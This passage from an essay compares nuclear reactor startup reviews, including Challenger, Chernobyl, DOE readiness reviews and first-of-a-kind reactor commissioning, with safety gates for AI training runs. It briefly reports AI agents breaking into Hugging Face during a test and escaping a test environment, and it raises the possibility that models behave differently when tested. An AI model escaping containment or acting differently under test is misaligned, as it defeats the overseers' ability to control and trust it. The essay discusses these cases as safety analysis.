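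Investigators study reviews that ended in disaster much more often than reviews that prevented one, so a case like Challenger can make reviews look worse than they are. Past successes can also hide a review's flaws. All 24 earlier shuttle missions had returned safely, some with damaged O-rings, and the commission concluded that managers came to treat the fault as an acceptable risk. A developer that had completed several runs with a faulty monitor could easily come to treat that fault the same way.

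### Who reviewed the Chernobyl test

Three months after Challenger, reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded during a safety test. The plant's staff were testing whether a turbine slowing down after its steam supply stopped could power cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over. They treated this as an electrical test because it concerned a generator. The plant's chief engineer approved the test program. Neither the organizations that had designed the reactor nor the nuclear regulator reviewed it, and Soviet rules at the time did not clearly require them to.

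The program called for a thermal power of at least 700 megawatts. After a delay of about nine hours at the request of the electricity grid operator, a new shift took over, and power fell almost to zero. The crew could raise it only to about 200 megawatts, where this type of reactor was unstable, but they continued. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the control rods at first sped up the reaction instead of stopping it, because graphite sections below the absorbing parts displaced water in the bottom of the core.

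The designers knew about this effect, which engineers had measured in 1983 during the startup tests of another reactor of the same type, in Lithuania. They had known about the fault for more than two years without correcting it, so they might not have stopped the Chernobyl test, but they were far more likely than electrical engineers to see why low power was dangerous.

An AI company could make the same mistake by calling an operation an evaluation or a routine update. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, which might not have seemed to need as much scrutiny as a new model. The choice of reviewers should therefore depend on what the operation could disturb, and someone outside the team requesting it should classify it. Chernobyl also supports letting approvals lapse when conditions change, because nobody had approved the test the crew was running at 200 megawatts.

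### Declaring readiness too early

Reviews also fail when managers call for one before they are ready. In 1992, the US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which independently oversees the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites, pressed the department to adopt consistent rules for readiness reviews. Under the rules that followed, managers had to get a facility ready before the review, and reviewers were supposed to confirm that it was ready rather than find out what still needed fixing.

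Fewer faults remain after a review if managers fix what they can beforehand. Suppose a facility has ten serious faults, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the faults present when they start. If managers have already fixed eight, 0.4 faults remain on average after the review, compared with two if managers have fixed none. The second review may look more successful, though, because it finds more faults.

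A facility can also be finished but far from working. In 2012, builders finished the Integrated Waste Treatment Unit in Idaho, a plant for turning liquid radioactive waste into solid grains. That June, during a trial with harmless material, a pressure surge during heating clogged the plant's filters. Engineers spent more than ten years on repairs, redesign and tests, and the plant began treating waste in 2023. The trial exposed the fault before any radioactive waste was in the plant, when it could do little damage.

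OpenAI's restart in August 2026 may be the nearest AI equivalent, because agents escaped from a test environment again the next month. A developer should have to make the kind of written declaration of readiness that the Department of Energy has dropped, and record how often its declarations were wrong. If reviewers find that the halt system doesn't work, they should return the whole file rather than help repair it and then approve their own advice.

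### A hazard without a starting moment

Even a well-run review may be unsuitable for AI training if training a model is too unlike starting a reactor. A reactor goes critical at a definite point, when *k* reaches 1, and its crew can watch that point approach. Training has no comparable point, because a model's abilities grow over weeks of pretraining, grow again during reinforcement learning, and can increase after release when somebody connects the model to new tools.

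A defender of the comparison can reply that a reactor also becomes more hazardous after it starts. Workers can handle fresh uranium fuel with little shielding, and most of the material that makes an accident so harmful forms later, as the reactor runs at power. Regulators still require operators to get permission before the first start.

This reply works as a defense of early permission. The start of a training run is also easy to identify, even when it's unclear when the danger begins. But developers have no measurement like *k* to watch, so they have to set hold points by date or by compute used, and a dangerous ability could appear between two of them. Permission at the start is therefore much less useful for a training run than for a reactor, unless further checks follow.

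### Limits from physics

Reactor operators also know from physics which values of *k* are dangerous. No agreed number separates a safe model from a dangerous one.

The best reply is that reactor designers have made bad predictions too. Bays and colleagues report that two kinds of computer model predicted that Japan's High Temperature Engineering Test Reactor would go critical with 16 columns of fuel, give or take one. It needed 19. Even after engineers corrected the faulty impurity data described earlier, they calculated 18, give or take one. Both original predictions relied on that faulty data, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right. Launch reviewers should likewise give little weight to agreement between two loss forecasts that rely on the same pilot runs.

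A defender could add that regulators had to choose how much reactor risk the public should accept, because it can't be derived from physics. In 1986, US regulators set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than a tenth of a percent to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. AI regulators could also choose a limit.

But reactors and training runs still differ greatly. The Japanese crew knew exactly what to measure and what result would be dangerous, even though their forecast was wrong. AI developers can, in good cases, forecast pretraining loss to within a fraction of a percent, but they can't say which loss would be dangerous. Regulators who set a maximum risk would also lack anything like the failure records for pumps and valves that engineers use to estimate the risk from a reactor.

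A launch gate can avoid part of this problem by setting limits that the developer's safeguards must meet. For example, reviewers can check whether the halt system stopped every copy within an hour, even if nobody knows how capable the model will be. Checking these limits can show whether the company is prepared for a given level of danger, but not whether the model will exceed that level.

### Shutting down and taking back

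Operators can shut down a reactor in seconds, but a developer can't recall a model once somebody has copied its weights. Running a stolen model takes far less computing power than training it. The two-terabyte model described earlier would fit in the memory of 25 H100 chips, and even renting 32 would cost about $88 an hour at the October price.

Shutting down a reactor does not immediately end the danger, however, because its fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but three cores melted after the tsunami cut off the power for cooling. Nobody can recall fallout either. While a developer holds every copy of a model, stopping the chips is more complete than shutting down a reactor, because a stored file does nothing until somebody runs it.

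The reactor comparison works better than it first appears while the model stays on the developer's machines, but it fails once someone takes a copy. A reactor can spread radioactive material over a large area, but nobody can restart it in another country, as they could a copied model. Stolen plutonium is a closer parallel to stolen weights, except that a thief can't duplicate plutonium. Theft protection is therefore more urgent for an AI developer than one would conclude from a reactor checklist alone.

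### Routine startups and first-of-a-kind reactors

The comparison with a routine reactor startup is weakest on experience. Operators may start one reactor hundreds of times, and each start improves their prediction of the next. Every frontier training run is partly new because its developer has changed the data, the scale or the training method, and often all three.

Training can be compared with commissioning a new kind of reactor. For this comparison, the survey by Bays and colleagues is more useful than a routine checklist, because the six reactor programs it covers all involved unfamiliar designs. A developer that used pilot runs, a registered forecast and hold points would be working much as those reactor crews did.

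Some of their tests checked a new design feature. In the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment in Tennessee, the fuel was dissolved in liquid salt that flowed through the core. The flow carried away material that would otherwise have released neutrons inside the core, where they would have made the reaction easier to control. The crew therefore measured the control rod position at which the reactor was critical, with the pump on and with it off, after every fourth addition of fuel. An AI developer that introduced a new reinforcement learning method could likewise train two copies of a pilot model, one with the method and one without, and compare their behavior.

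A working group of about 30 reactor specialists has been drafting a standard for starting advanced reactors. The draft sorts measurements by purpose. Crews must take the ones that demonstrate safety, should take the ones that establish how much margin there is, and may take the ones that only help improve computer models. AI developers could sort their tests the same way, so that a team short of time would drop a benchmark comparison before a test of the monitors.

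Commissioning a first-of-a-kind reactor is the closer match, but that process ends once the reactor has passed its tests. Its operators can then run the same design within known limits for decades, whereas a leading AI developer starts on a different model within months. The developer would be commissioning something new almost all the time and would rarely earn the lighter checks that a familiar reactor gets.

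The other difference is that an AI model might change its behavior because it is being tested, which a reactor does not do. A reactor's instruments can give misleading readings, as the detectors at Fort St. Vrain did, but commissioning crews can resolve most surprises by measuring again with better instruments. AI testers who get a reassuring result may still not know whether the model would act the same way outside the test.
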